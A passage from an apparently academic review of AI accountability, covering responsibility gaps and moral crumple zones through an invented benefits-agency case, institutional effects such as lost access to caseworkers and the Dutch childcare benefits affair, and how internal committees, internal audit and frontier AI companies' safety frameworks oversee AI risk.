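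Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a term that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace to Thompson (1980) and Bovens (1998). The Cambridge chapter distinguishes it sharply from a responsibility gap. With many hands, responsible people exist but outsiders struggle to establish who did what, whereas in a true gap even a perfect investigation would not find a responsible person, because there isn't one.

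Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are less strict and treat the problem of many hands as one cause of responsibility gaps. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones. The chapter's distinction between many hands and responsibility gaps is more useful for a review because the two problems need different remedies. Better records can solve a problem of many hands, but they can't identify a culprit if there isn't one.

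Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over. At the agency, the caseworker is the obvious candidate because her name is on the decision. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's related 2016 warning that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. An organisation that has disciplined a caseworker may believe it has dealt with the problem, so a crumple zone can hide both a true gap and a problem of many hands.

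### Five questions for each person

To tell these situations apart, reviewers can take a sample of harmful decisions and trace each one back through everyone who contributed to it, including people outside the organisation. They ask five questions about each person or firm:

- **Did they know?** This covers both the specific error and the general risk. If the answer is no, reviewers also ask whether it was anyone's job to find out.
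- **Could they have acted?** A caseworker may be able to dismiss a flag, for example, while only the vendor can repair the software.
- **Did they have the time and authority?** A power that exists only on paper doesn't count. If dismissing a flag requires a manager's approval that takes three weeks, the caseworker doesn't have much control.
- **Did they have to explain?** Reviewers check who could demand an explanation, and whether the person knew enough to give one.
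- **Did anything follow?** Consequences could include a correction, compensation, a contract penalty or discipline.

The first three questions test for culpability, since they cover knowledge and control. The fourth tests for both kinds of accountability, because the claimant and a public forum may each need an explanation. The fifth covers the consequences in Bovens's definition of accountability. No question covers active responsibility directly, but a review can find a gap in it when someone could have acted but didn't realise it was her job.

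Reviewers should rely on records made at the time wherever possible. They need to know which version of the model was running, what the caseworker saw on her screen, which warnings the vendor had sent, and what the contract required. Interviews can fill in the rest, although people may misremember what they knew.

### Tracing one wrongly refused claim

Suppose a claimant works at a bakery that changes its registered name in May. His payslips now show two names, so the model counts two employers and flags him for failing to declare a second job. The caseworker writes to ask for proof of all his income but doesn't mention a second employer, so he sends bank statements, which don't show whether he has one. She refuses the claim, and he wins his appeal nine weeks later.

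The reviewers trace the decision and find the following:

| | Did they know? | Could they have acted, with enough time and authority? | Did they have to explain? | Did anything follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | No. She had never heard of the fault | Yes. She could dismiss flags, and checking the company register takes ten minutes | Yes, to the appeals officer | A warning and extra training |
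| Team manager | Partly. Three similar appeals had succeeded that spring | Yes. He could have warned his team | No. His monthly report covers only speed and backlog | Nothing |
| Model owner in the agency's data team | Yes. The vendor's release notes listed the fault | Yes. He could have switched off this type of flag | Only if the model stopped running | Nothing |
| Vendor | Yes. Its testers had found the fault | Yes, but it put off the repair for six months | No. The contract required only a list of known faults | Nothing |
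| Agency head | No, but she never asked for error figures | Yes. She could suspend the model | Yes, to the minister, but she had no figures on the model's errors | Nothing |

The model owner and the vendor both knew about the fault and could have prevented the harm, so this case is a problem of many hands, not a culpability gap. Reviewers still have to decide how much blame each deserves. The vendor could argue that it disclosed the fault, and the model owner could argue that the release notes listed 40 other faults.

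The other three gaps also appear in this case. The first is a gap in moral accountability. When the claimant asked why the agency had refused him, the caseworker could only repeat that he had two employers, because nobody had told her how the model counts them. The other two are gaps in public accountability. The vendor did not have to explain its delay to any public body, and the agency head had to answer to the minister but lacked the information to do so.

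The model owner thought warning caseworkers was the fraud unit's job, while the fraud unit didn't know there was anything to warn them about. This is a gap in active responsibility, and probably the easiest to fix. The team manager's case is harder to classify. If he knew he should look for patterns in appeals but had never learned how, he needs training rather than a reminder.

The caseworker was the moral crumple zone, the only person who faced consequences even though she knew less about the fault than the team manager, the model owner or the vendor. She may still bear some blame, since a careful caseworker might have checked the register. But training only her would not help the next claimant whose employer changes its name if a colleague handles his claim.

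If the vendor's testers had not found the fault, and no reasonable test would have revealed it, there might have been a true culpability gap for the first claimant affected. But by the time three appeals had succeeded, the agency had evidence of a pattern, and someone should have looked into it. Some culpability gaps are therefore temporary, and how long they last depends on how quickly the organisation learns from its mistakes.

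### From one case to a pattern

The agency can't learn from a single case whether its caseworkers usually take the blame. Suppose reviewers recheck a random sample of all refusals, including those that claimants didn't appeal. They find 30 that were wrong and trace each one. The table shows the number of cases in which the answer to each question was yes.

| | Knew or should have known, and could have acted | Had to explain | Faced a consequence |
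|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | 3 | 27 | 21 |
| Team manager | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Model owner | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Vendor | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Agency head | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 30 cases, caseworkers faced a consequence in 21 but had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm in only three. In at least 18 cases, they were blamed for harm they could not reasonably have prevented. The vendor could have prevented the harm in 19 of the 30 cases and never faced a consequence. This mismatch is much stronger evidence of a crumple zone than one caseworker's complaint.

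In four of the 30 cases, nobody met the conditions in the first column, so these are the candidates for a true culpability gap. They make up 13% of the sample (95% Wilson interval about 5% to 30%), so the agency can't say whether such cases are rare or fairly common. It can say that in most of its wrongful refusals, someone could have prevented the error.

The counts depend on judgement, especially about what people should have known, so two reviewers should score each case separately and then compare answers. If they often disagree about the vendor, for instance, the agency probably has no clear standard for what it expects of vendors, and the review can report that as a finding.

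### Problems with tracing decisions

To a reviewer who knows that the bakery changed its name, the caseworker's mistake will look obvious in hindsight. To test whether it was obvious at the time, the agency could give a second reviewer the file as it stood on the day of the refusal, mixed with files in which the refusal was correct. If she misses the mistake too, it would be unfair to say that the caseworker should have caught it.

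A review that blames people for what they knew may also encourage them to avoid finding out. The model owner in the example would have looked better if he had never opened the release notes. Asking whether someone should have known reduces this incentive, because deliberate ignorance no longer protects them. The question only works if the organisation has written down in advance who has to read the release notes, check the appeals and ask for error figures.

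People may also hide information if they expect an interview to end in punishment. Kiener's distinction between answering for an outcome and deserving blame for it helps here, whether or not his wider theory is right. Reviewers can ask everyone in the chain to explain what they did without implying wrongdoing, and leave discipline to a separate process. The agency can't promise to rule out discipline, because some people may have concealed a serious fault.

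Finally, reviewers may be unable to trace responsibility outside the organisation if a vendor refuses to disclose what it knew. They can't fill in the vendor's row of the table by guessing, so they should leave it blank and record the refusal as a gap in public accountability. This gap may be the review's most important finding if the vendor is the only party that can repair the model.

### Closing the gaps

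Each gap needs a different remedy. For a gap in moral accountability, the agency could require the software to give a specific reason for each flag, and caseworkers to include that reason in their letters. The bakery worker could then have explained the change of name before the refusal. For a gap in public accountability, the agency could add a contract term requiring the vendor to explain known faults and delays to the body that reviews the model.

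Closing a gap in active responsibility means giving a named person a specific duty, such as passing on every fault in the release notes that could affect a claim. That person also needs the time and training to do it, or the gap will remain even though the agency has assigned the duty.

A true culpability gap is harder to close because, by definition, nobody deserves blame. The agency could still compensate claimants without waiting for anyone to admit fault. Matthias notes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

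People can also volunteer to answer for a system. Champagne says he and Tonkens have argued that someone can accept blame for a machine's actions in advance. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, examines whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. If a public agency names someone before launch, claimants know whom to approach, and that person has a reason to ask about errors early.

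Who accepts responsibility matters more than the declaration itself. It makes sense for the agency head to accept it because she can suspend the model, demand figures from the data team and renegotiate the contract. If she delegates it to a caseworker who can do none of these things, the agency will have deliberately created a moral crumple zone.

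## Effects on the institution that uses the system

Even if the head of the hypothetical benefits agency accepts responsibility for the model, a claimant needs a way to reach someone who can change a decision. An AI system can remove that route without making any single decision worse. This would be an institutional effect because it is a lasting change in who can challenge the organisation. Institutional effects are a narrower category than the large-scale impacts that Rao and colleagues list, which extend to human flourishing in general.

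### When accuracy rises and access falls

Suppose the agency gets 1,200 of its 40,000 claims wrong in the year before launch and 900 in the year after, so its accuracy rises from 97% to 97.75%. Before launch, claimants could phone their caseworker, and caseworkers corrected 800 of the errors within a week. After launch, calls go to a help desk whose staff can read out a decision but can't change it. Claimants now get only 20 errors corrected, all through formal appeals. The number of uncorrected errors rises from 400 to 880.

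The agency has stopped putting claimants through to its caseworkers, who can still correct errors as well as before. A test for capability loss would therefore detect no problem, and an outcome review that scored only first decisions would show an improvement.

A thorough outcome review that counts lasting errors would reveal most of the harm done when claimants cannot reach an official, but not all of it. Some claimants need an exception to a rule that the agency applied correctly, and nobody can say whether such a decision was right until an official with the power to make an exception has considered it. Agencies also learn from complaints that a rule is producing results nobody intended.

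### Discretion moves from caseworkers to designers

Discretion is the room a rule leaves for an official's judgement. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how discretion moved in two Dutch agencies that automated their work with ordinary rule-based software.

Officials who awarded student grants once judged each student individually. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Computers took over more of the work from the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. After a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

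Traffic fines changed faster. Before 1990, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the new system, cameras recorded most speeding offences, a computer issued the fines, and the law no longer allowed that reduction. At first, the penalty notices didn't include the collection agency's phone number.

Discretion moved from officials to the designers of these systems, who had to decide what vague legal terms meant. In the student grant system, they interpreted a rule on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected. Bovens and Zouridis compare this work to legislation, since a single choice affects every case.

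At the benefits agency, the data team could lower the threshold so that the model flags 14% of claims instead of 10%. That would start 1,600 more investigations a year, far more than any caseworker could start alone.

Partial automation may be the worst arrangement. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson in which most errors occurred when officials relied too heavily on software that gave them incomplete support. The two Dutch cases come from large agencies that handle thousands of routine legal decisions, so they may not generalize well to teaching, nursing or policing.

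### Work moves to reviewers and appeal bodies

When AI speeds up one stage of a process, the next stage has to handle the extra work. The most detailed evidence comes from software development. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within 12 months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague would normally check.

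| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes with automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per developer reached 2.09 times the baseline. The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times but its pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment. These figures imply roughly nine times as many changes that no human reviewed. The company measured success by completed changes per engineer, which did not reveal any of this.

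AI accounted for only part of the extra output. After accounting for company-wide trends, He and colleagues associated AI use with a gain of about 1.46 times, and even this estimate is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. They also found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, although this measure can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain.

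*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors produced most of it.

Automating code review as well may not solve the problems caused by a higher volume of code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 39% to 46% of surveyed developers used AI to draft review comments that a human then checked, but its results do not support the idea that AI review removes those problems.

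The benefits agency could have the same problem with appeals. Suppose its appeals officers can decide 40 cases a year, and the model's flags raise the number of appeals from 40 to 60 a year. The backlog would grow by 20 cases a year. After two years it would reach 40, and a claimant who appealed then would wait a year for a decision. The fraud unit's figures would not show this delay.

### Many institutions repeat the same errors

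If several organisations use the same model, they may make the same mistakes about the same people. Suppose three agencies each wrongly flag 1% of honest claimants. If their errors are independent, an honest claimant who deals with all three has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrongly flagged by all of them. If they use the same model and data, the chance is one in a hundred. The total number of wrongful flags is the same, but they fall on the same people, and no agency's decision serves as a check on another's.

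A shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of decisions, even if it is more accurate than human judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for a model of two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the applicants independently or use the same, more accurate algorithm. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining applicant.

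An invented example shows how this works. Only one of three applicants is good. A firm's own ranking puts her first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When she isn't ranked first, she is equally likely to be second or third. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44% | 40.5% |
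| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whether or not its rival uses it. But when both use it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring a good applicant, down from 44% when neither did. The chance that either firm hires her falls from 88% to 85%, because a second firm using the same ranking repeats the first firm's mistake, while one with an independent ranking can spot a good applicant the first firm missed.

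The loss in this example is small, and other research suggests that such losses may often be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open how much harm monoculture does in other models. Benefits agencies don't compete for claimants, so the hiring result doesn't directly apply to them. The greater concern for these agencies is that they could all wrongly flag the same person.

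### Leaving the vendor becomes expensive

An agency may come to depend on its vendor because the vendor holds the agency's records, staff know only that vendor's interface, or the agency can no longer work without the model. Suppose switching vendors would cost €900,000: €200,000 to choose a new supplier, €150,000 to move data, €250,000 to retrain staff and €300,000 to run the old and new models side by side. If the agency expects to need a model for three more years, its vendor can charge almost €300,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching saves money.

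If both sides know that the agency can't realistically switch vendors, the agency will find it harder to negotiate the price, insist on a prompt repair or get an explanation of a fault.

Costs can also rise because staff use a tool more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, an AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. However, the company stopped using another tool, Cursor, in February 2026, so heavy use of AI does not always prevent an organisation from leaving a supplier.

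### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused many parents of fraud or made them repay far more childcare benefit than their mistakes justified, affecting tens of thousands of families. An algorithm contributed, but the law, the fraud policy and the courts probably caused more of the harm.

The authority paid the benefit in advance and checked claims later. In 2013, after news reports that gangs had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, politicians demanded tougher action against fraud. The authority set up a team to investigate childcare agencies it suspected of helping parents cheat, and the team sometimes stopped payments to all of an agency's clients. In 2014, about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven lost their benefits this way. Officials asked parents for evidence, often without saying what was missing, and some parents waited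 years for an answer to their objections.

The authority also read the law as all or nothing. If a parent had received €10,000 in a year but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €400 of her own share of the costs, she could owe the full €10,000. The law had no hardship clause that let officials make an exception. If officials decided that a parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, they refused her an ordinary repayment plan.

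The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading for years. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the authority could reduce the amount in proportion to the mistake, and it later acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, had already written in March 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

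Journalists and members of parliament eventually exposed the affair. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law and criticised parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose childcare benefit claims for manual checks. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores.

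The model therefore influenced who was scrutinised, and law and policy determined what happened to them next. If the authority had picked claims at random, the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents over small mistakes, though people without Dutch nationality would have been less heavily affected. With the same model and a proportionate rule, the discrimination would have remained but the debts would have been much smaller. The model also does not explain the Eindhoven case, because investigators there had targeted the childcare agency.

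### Does AI erode institutions or make them easier to inspect?

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" and argue that AI damages institutions even when people use it as intended. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a field such as law or medicine, not an organisation such as a court or hospital. Institutions last, they argue, because experienced people pass on their expertise, decisions go through stages at which someone can object, and colleagues develop a shared purpose. They think AI weakens all three as people hand over skilled tasks, skip stages of a decision and deal less with each other.

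The mechanism is plausible, since a caseworker who no longer discusses strange claims with her manager has fewer chances to point out that a rule is unfair. But the prediction goes well beyond the evidence. The company that He and colleagues studied reduced its human review and kept working, at least in the short term.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey by asking what they were comparing AI with. Many people who might use AI for legal help, for example, can't afford a lawyer. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the exchange for Jotwell, thinks this reply somewhat misses the point, but notes that commitment to institutional roles and rules was declining before AI. He suggests that AI may be accelerating the decline rather than causing it.

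Human discretion can also be arbitrary and hard to inspect. Besides the student with the car, Bovens and Zouridis mention a girl who received a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Software that applies fixed rules would do this only if someone had written it into the rules. Reviewers can also rerun a model on past claims with only the applicants' nationality changed, which they can't do with an official.

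In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make government easier to oversee. Courts, legislators and the public could use it to search large records and find the assumptions behind a decision. He proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions. He also proposes that the law specify when a model update amounts to changing a rule and so requires a new public procedure.

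These benefits depend on what the agency records and who can see it. The case for inspectable systems is strong for the part of a decision that the software makes, but inspection doesn't help a claimant who needs an exception and can't find anyone with the power to grant one.

### Indicators that reviewers can collect

Reviewers can track institutional effects with five indicators, preferably starting before launch so that they have a baseline.

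| Indicator | What to record | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | Number filed, share upheld, time to a decision | A new benefit rule, better legal aid, press coverage |
| Access to a person | Days until a claimant speaks to someone who can change the decision | Staff cuts, a new phone system |
| Exceptions | Number granted, and the reasons | A stricter law, fewer unusual claims |
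| Thresholds | Each change, who approved it, how many people it affects | A minister's fraud policy |
| Cost of leaving the vendor | Money and time needed to replace the system | Procurement rules, old data formats |

A fall in appeals may mean that decisions have improved or that claimants have given up. The share of appeals upheld can help distinguish the two. If appeals fall from 40 to 20 a year while the share upheld rises from 50% to 80%, perhaps only people with very strong cases still appeal. Rechecking a random sample of refusals would help to settle which explanation is right.

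Average waiting times can overstate access because they leave out claimants who never reach anyone. Suppose reviewers follow 50 claimants who are trying to get a decision reconsidered. Twenty reach someone with authority after an average of 12 days, while the other 30 are still trying after 60 days. The 12-day average excludes those 30 claimants, and the median wait for the whole group is more than 60 days.

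Reviewers should check whether officials can still grant exceptions in practice. If the number granted falls to zero, the software may have no field for them. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses and panels of clients who can point out unjust results that the designers did not foresee.

The record of threshold changes should show whether the person who approved each change had the authority. If the data team made six changes in a year and the agency head knew about one, control over policy has moved to the data team without anyone deciding that it should. To check the estimated cost of leaving the vendor, the agency can ask for a full export of its data and see whether another supplier can read it.

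### What the indicators cannot attribute to AI

None of these indicators alone can show that AI caused a change, because an agency may cut staff or move services online at the same time as it introduces a model.

Comparisons within the organisation may not show how a system affects the institution as a whole. In a study by He and colleagues, developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could estimate how it affected each developer's output. But the company had only one review process, so they could describe how that process changed but not estimate how much of the change AI caused. The benefits agency would have the same difficulty with a staggered rollout, because caseworkers with and without the system would send their appeals to the same officers.

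Comparing the agency with similar ones that have not adopted a model would give somewhat better evidence, as long as their laws and budgets changed in similar ways. Reviewers can also look for a specific link between the system and a change in the agency, such as letters that stopped naming a caseworker on the day the new software went live.

The agency can restore a phone line to someone with the power to change decisions even before it knows the cause, but it needs to know the cause before it relies on withdrawing the model as a remedy. If the Dutch tax authority had only switched off its risk model, parents would still have faced the all-or-nothing rule.

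## Internal committees and internal audit

Someone at the invented benefits agency has to gather evidence about the model's effects, question the managers and get a response. The obvious candidates are existing staff, who might sit on a committee that reviews AI systems or work in internal audit, which checks an organisation's risk management and reports to its board. Insiders know the organisation and can get its records, but their careers depend on it.

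### The three lines model

Many organisations divide up the work of managing risk according to the three lines model. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied it to companies that develop AI, but it also suits an organisation that only uses AI:

- The first line provides the service and manages the risks that come with it. At the agency, this is the fraud unit and the data team.
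- The second line helps the first line to manage risk, and also monitors and challenges it. The agency's risk manager, lawyers and privacy staff belong here.
- The third line is internal audit. It checks the work of the other two lines and tells the board what it finds.

The board is above the three lines, while external auditors and regulators are outside them. We assume that the agency has a board that oversees the agency head and includes members from outside the agency.

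The boundary between the first and second lines depends on who makes the decisions. A lawyer who writes an opinion on the fraud model is in the second line, but one who is responsible for making it comply with the law is in the first.

The model spread after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, which risk management failures had helped cause. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a global professional association, publishes the best-known version. It issued a new one on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the revision keeps the core structure and expands its coverage of accountability, independence and coordination.

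The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Some research looks at internal audit alone, such as a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. But an audit can lower perceived risk by reassuring managers, even if the actual risk hasn't changed.

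Critics also argue that the model gives a false sense of security, because when several people share responsibility, no one is truly accountable. An organisation can use the model to identify missing roles, but filling the roles in all three lines doesn't prove that its risks are under control.

### Four bodies that are easy to confuse

An organisation may have several groups with "AI", "risk" or "governance" in their names. Names and membership vary, but there are four main jobs:

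| Body | Mandate | Typical members | Evidence it receives | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch board | Decide whether a system may go into use | Senior managers, with technical and legal advisers | Test results, impact assessment, vendor's documents | Approve, refuse or set conditions |
| Standing review committee | Judge whether a system in use should continue as it is | Risk, legal and data specialists, people who do the work, someone who can speak for claimants | Outcome reviews, seeded-error tests, appeals, incidents | Question managers, and recommend or order changes |
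| Risk committee of the board | Oversee how much risk the organisation takes | Mainly board members who don't run the organisation | Reports from the head of risk | Question senior managers, and have the board overrule or replace them |
| Internal audit | Check whether controls and the other bodies' work are effective | Auditors who don't build, run or manage the system | In principle, any record, system or member of staff | Report to the board, usually through its audit committee |

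A launch board makes management decisions, so it belongs to the first line. A standing committee usually belongs to the second line, although one that can order a system to be suspended also takes on some first-line responsibility.

The fault that cost the bakery worker his benefit, which was described in the vendor's release notes, shows how the jobs differ. If the fault arrived in an update, the launch board never considered it. The standing committee should ask how many claimants it has affected and whether to switch off that type of flag. The board's risk committee should ask whether the total number of mistaken flags is still acceptable. Internal audit should find out why the release notes never reached the standing committee.

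If internal audit counted the mistaken flags every month, it would be doing the committee's job, and nobody independent would be left to check the work. The head of internal audit sometimes takes on second-line duties, especially in a small organisation. IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* calls for safeguards to protect the auditors' independence when this happens. For example, if the agency's head of internal audit chaired the standing committee, the board could hire an outside firm to audit that committee.

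An organisation with only a few AI systems might have one group both approve launches and review the systems in use. This saves time, but the members then have to judge their own approvals and may be slow to admit a mistake.

### The argument for internal audit of AI

On every board, the members who don't run the organisation work part-time and learn about risks mostly from the executives they oversee. Those executives may tell the board what they think it wants to hear. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes internal audit as a second source of information for the board. The head of risk tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report.

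He was writing about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. As far as he could tell from public information, none of them had a function that evaluated whether their risk management worked. He expects such a function to have three benefits.

Auditors could find practices that look sound but don't work. A company may draw the wrong conclusions from testing its own models because nobody tested for a particular ability, because laboratory results don't carry over to ordinary use, or because the people who ran the tests want to release the model. Auditors could examine how the company chose its tests and challenge convenient interpretations of the results.

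Second, the board would be better informed. In 2023, members of OpenAI's board reportedly felt that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had withheld important information. The board dismissed him, and several members then had to resign after protests. Schuett uses the episode to show how damaging an information gap can be, but doesn't claim that internal audit would have prevented it.

Third, employees who fear retaliation from their managers could take concerns to internal audit. He acknowledges that this is not a typical task for auditors, but it could suit them because they are independent of management and can keep sensitive information inside the company.

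Internal audit would also slow the company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4. If auditors had found a serious flaw in the methods, the company might have had to repeat the work, which could have taken weeks or months. Schuett thinks such a delay could be in the interest of both the company and society, since a rushed release can damage the company's finances and reputation.

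The argument also applies to the benefits agency, though the stakes are lower. Its board can't tell from the fraud unit's reports whether the unit measures the right things. But the argument is theoretical, and rests on experience in other industries rather than at AI developers.

### What to audit, who does it and what they can see

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turn the general argument into a set of design choices. The first is what to audit, which can be the model itself, the technical and organisational systems around it, or its governance, meaning who makes decisions and who oversees them. The ratings below are the paper's judgements, not measurements, and the examples apply them to the agency.

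| Object of the audit | Example at the agency | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do the tests of the flags' accuracy hold up? | Fast | High | Whether anyone catches the model's mistakes |
| Surrounding system | Do the logs record every flag and override? | Moderately fast | Medium | How often the model makes mistakes |
| Governance | Did the right person approve each change of threshold? | Slowly | Low | Whether the technical controls work |

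Findings about a frontier model go out of date quickly because users keep discovering new ways around its safeguards. The agency's fraud model is fixed between updates and far fewer people attack it, so an audit of it should stay useful for longer, unless the claims themselves change.

A governance audit is the cheapest option, but an organisation can pass one while its controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that suffered a large data breach in 2017. Equifax had documented its risks and written policies for handling incidents, but attackers exploited known software weaknesses that it had not repaired. An auditor who read only the policies could have missed those weaknesses.

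The second choice is who does the work:

- In-house auditors know the organisation and can follow up on repairs. They also keep sensitive information inside. However, outsiders may feel that the organisation is marking its own homework, and auditors who come from the technical teams may end up checking controls they helped to design.
- An outside firm can start quickly with an established method, and it looks more independent. But it knows less about how the organisation really works, needs access to sensitive material, and has a conflict of interest if it also sells consultancy to the same client.
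- In a shared arrangement, an internal head of audit plans the work and brings in specialists where the team lacks skills. This requires a clear agreement about who is responsible for each finding.

The paper favours keeping an internal head of audit who can call on outside specialists. That also seems right for the agency, which probably can't justify a full-time expert on fraud models but needs someone who remembers last year's findings. The choice needn't be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, moved from a fully outsourced internal audit to a shared one and then to a largely in-house team between 2018 and 2024.

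A shortage of skilled people may be the main constraint. Schuett notes that few candidates know both AI and internal audit, so developers will have to train auditors in AI, train AI specialists in auditing, or do both.

The third choice is what auditors can see. Gomez and colleagues use four categories of information, which get more sensitive from the first to the last. Suppose that the agency's auditors want to know whether anyone changes the model's threshold without permission:

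1. Structural information covers policies and organisation charts. The policy says that only the agency head may approve a change.
2. Procedural information covers the written steps. The data team has a form for requesting approval.
3. Operational information covers what people really do. In interviews, two analysts say that they skip the form when they are busy.
4. Technical information covers the system itself. The logs show six changes in a year, but there is only one signed form.

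Auditors who saw only the policy and the blank form would correctly conclude that the control was well designed, but they might let the board believe that it worked. According to the logs, staff bypassed it five times out of six.

The agency has little reason to keep its auditors away from the logs. A frontier developer has a harder choice, because each person with access to a powerful model adds to the risk that it will be stolen, and a thief could do great harm with it. Gomez and colleagues suggest compromises such as secure rooms, time limits and monitored sessions. If auditors still can't get what they need, they should offer only limited assurance and explain which conclusions the missing evidence affects, so that the board doesn't mistake a review of documents for a test of the system.

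### What twelve AI companies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines whether leading developers commit to bodies like these. A frontier safety framework is a company's account of how it will manage catastrophic risks from its models. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard.

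The companies' overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and the median was 18%. The table shows the scores for three of the bodies.

| Body | Highest score | Next highest | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of managers | G42, 90% | Meta, 25% | 10% or less |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic, 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Anthropic and G42, 25% | Google DeepMind and xAI, 10%; the other seven, 0% |

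Seven companies scored 0% on internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Even Microsoft's framework says only that it is subject to the company's general governance procedures, including independent internal audit. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks from AI or only check that staff had followed the procedure.

These scores measure published documents, not conduct, so a company that scores zero may still have internal auditors. Schuett reported in 2022 that the big technology companies all seemed to have them, though they often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. Those companies may lack only a commitment to have their existing auditors examine AI. A company can also get credit for promises it doesn't keep. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without the document of test results that it had promised in its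 framework.

The scores for G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, deserve extra caution because SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, contributed to G42's framework, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee is in a stronger position, because it can demand information and the board can reverse a decision. The framework does not mention an internal auditor who could check whether the reports are reliable.

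Changes to the frameworks have not always increased oversight. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils to review its decisions. The next version, which the researchers scored, refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell who is responsible. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version that the researchers had scored. The new version drops the company's promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation of the change. The scores in the table don't reflect this revision.

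A company that matched the best framework on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median is 20%, the largest such gap in the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could close much of this gap by adopting existing practices, whereas nobody may yet know how to measure some of the risks. Banks have had internal auditors and risk committees for decades, which supports this reading.

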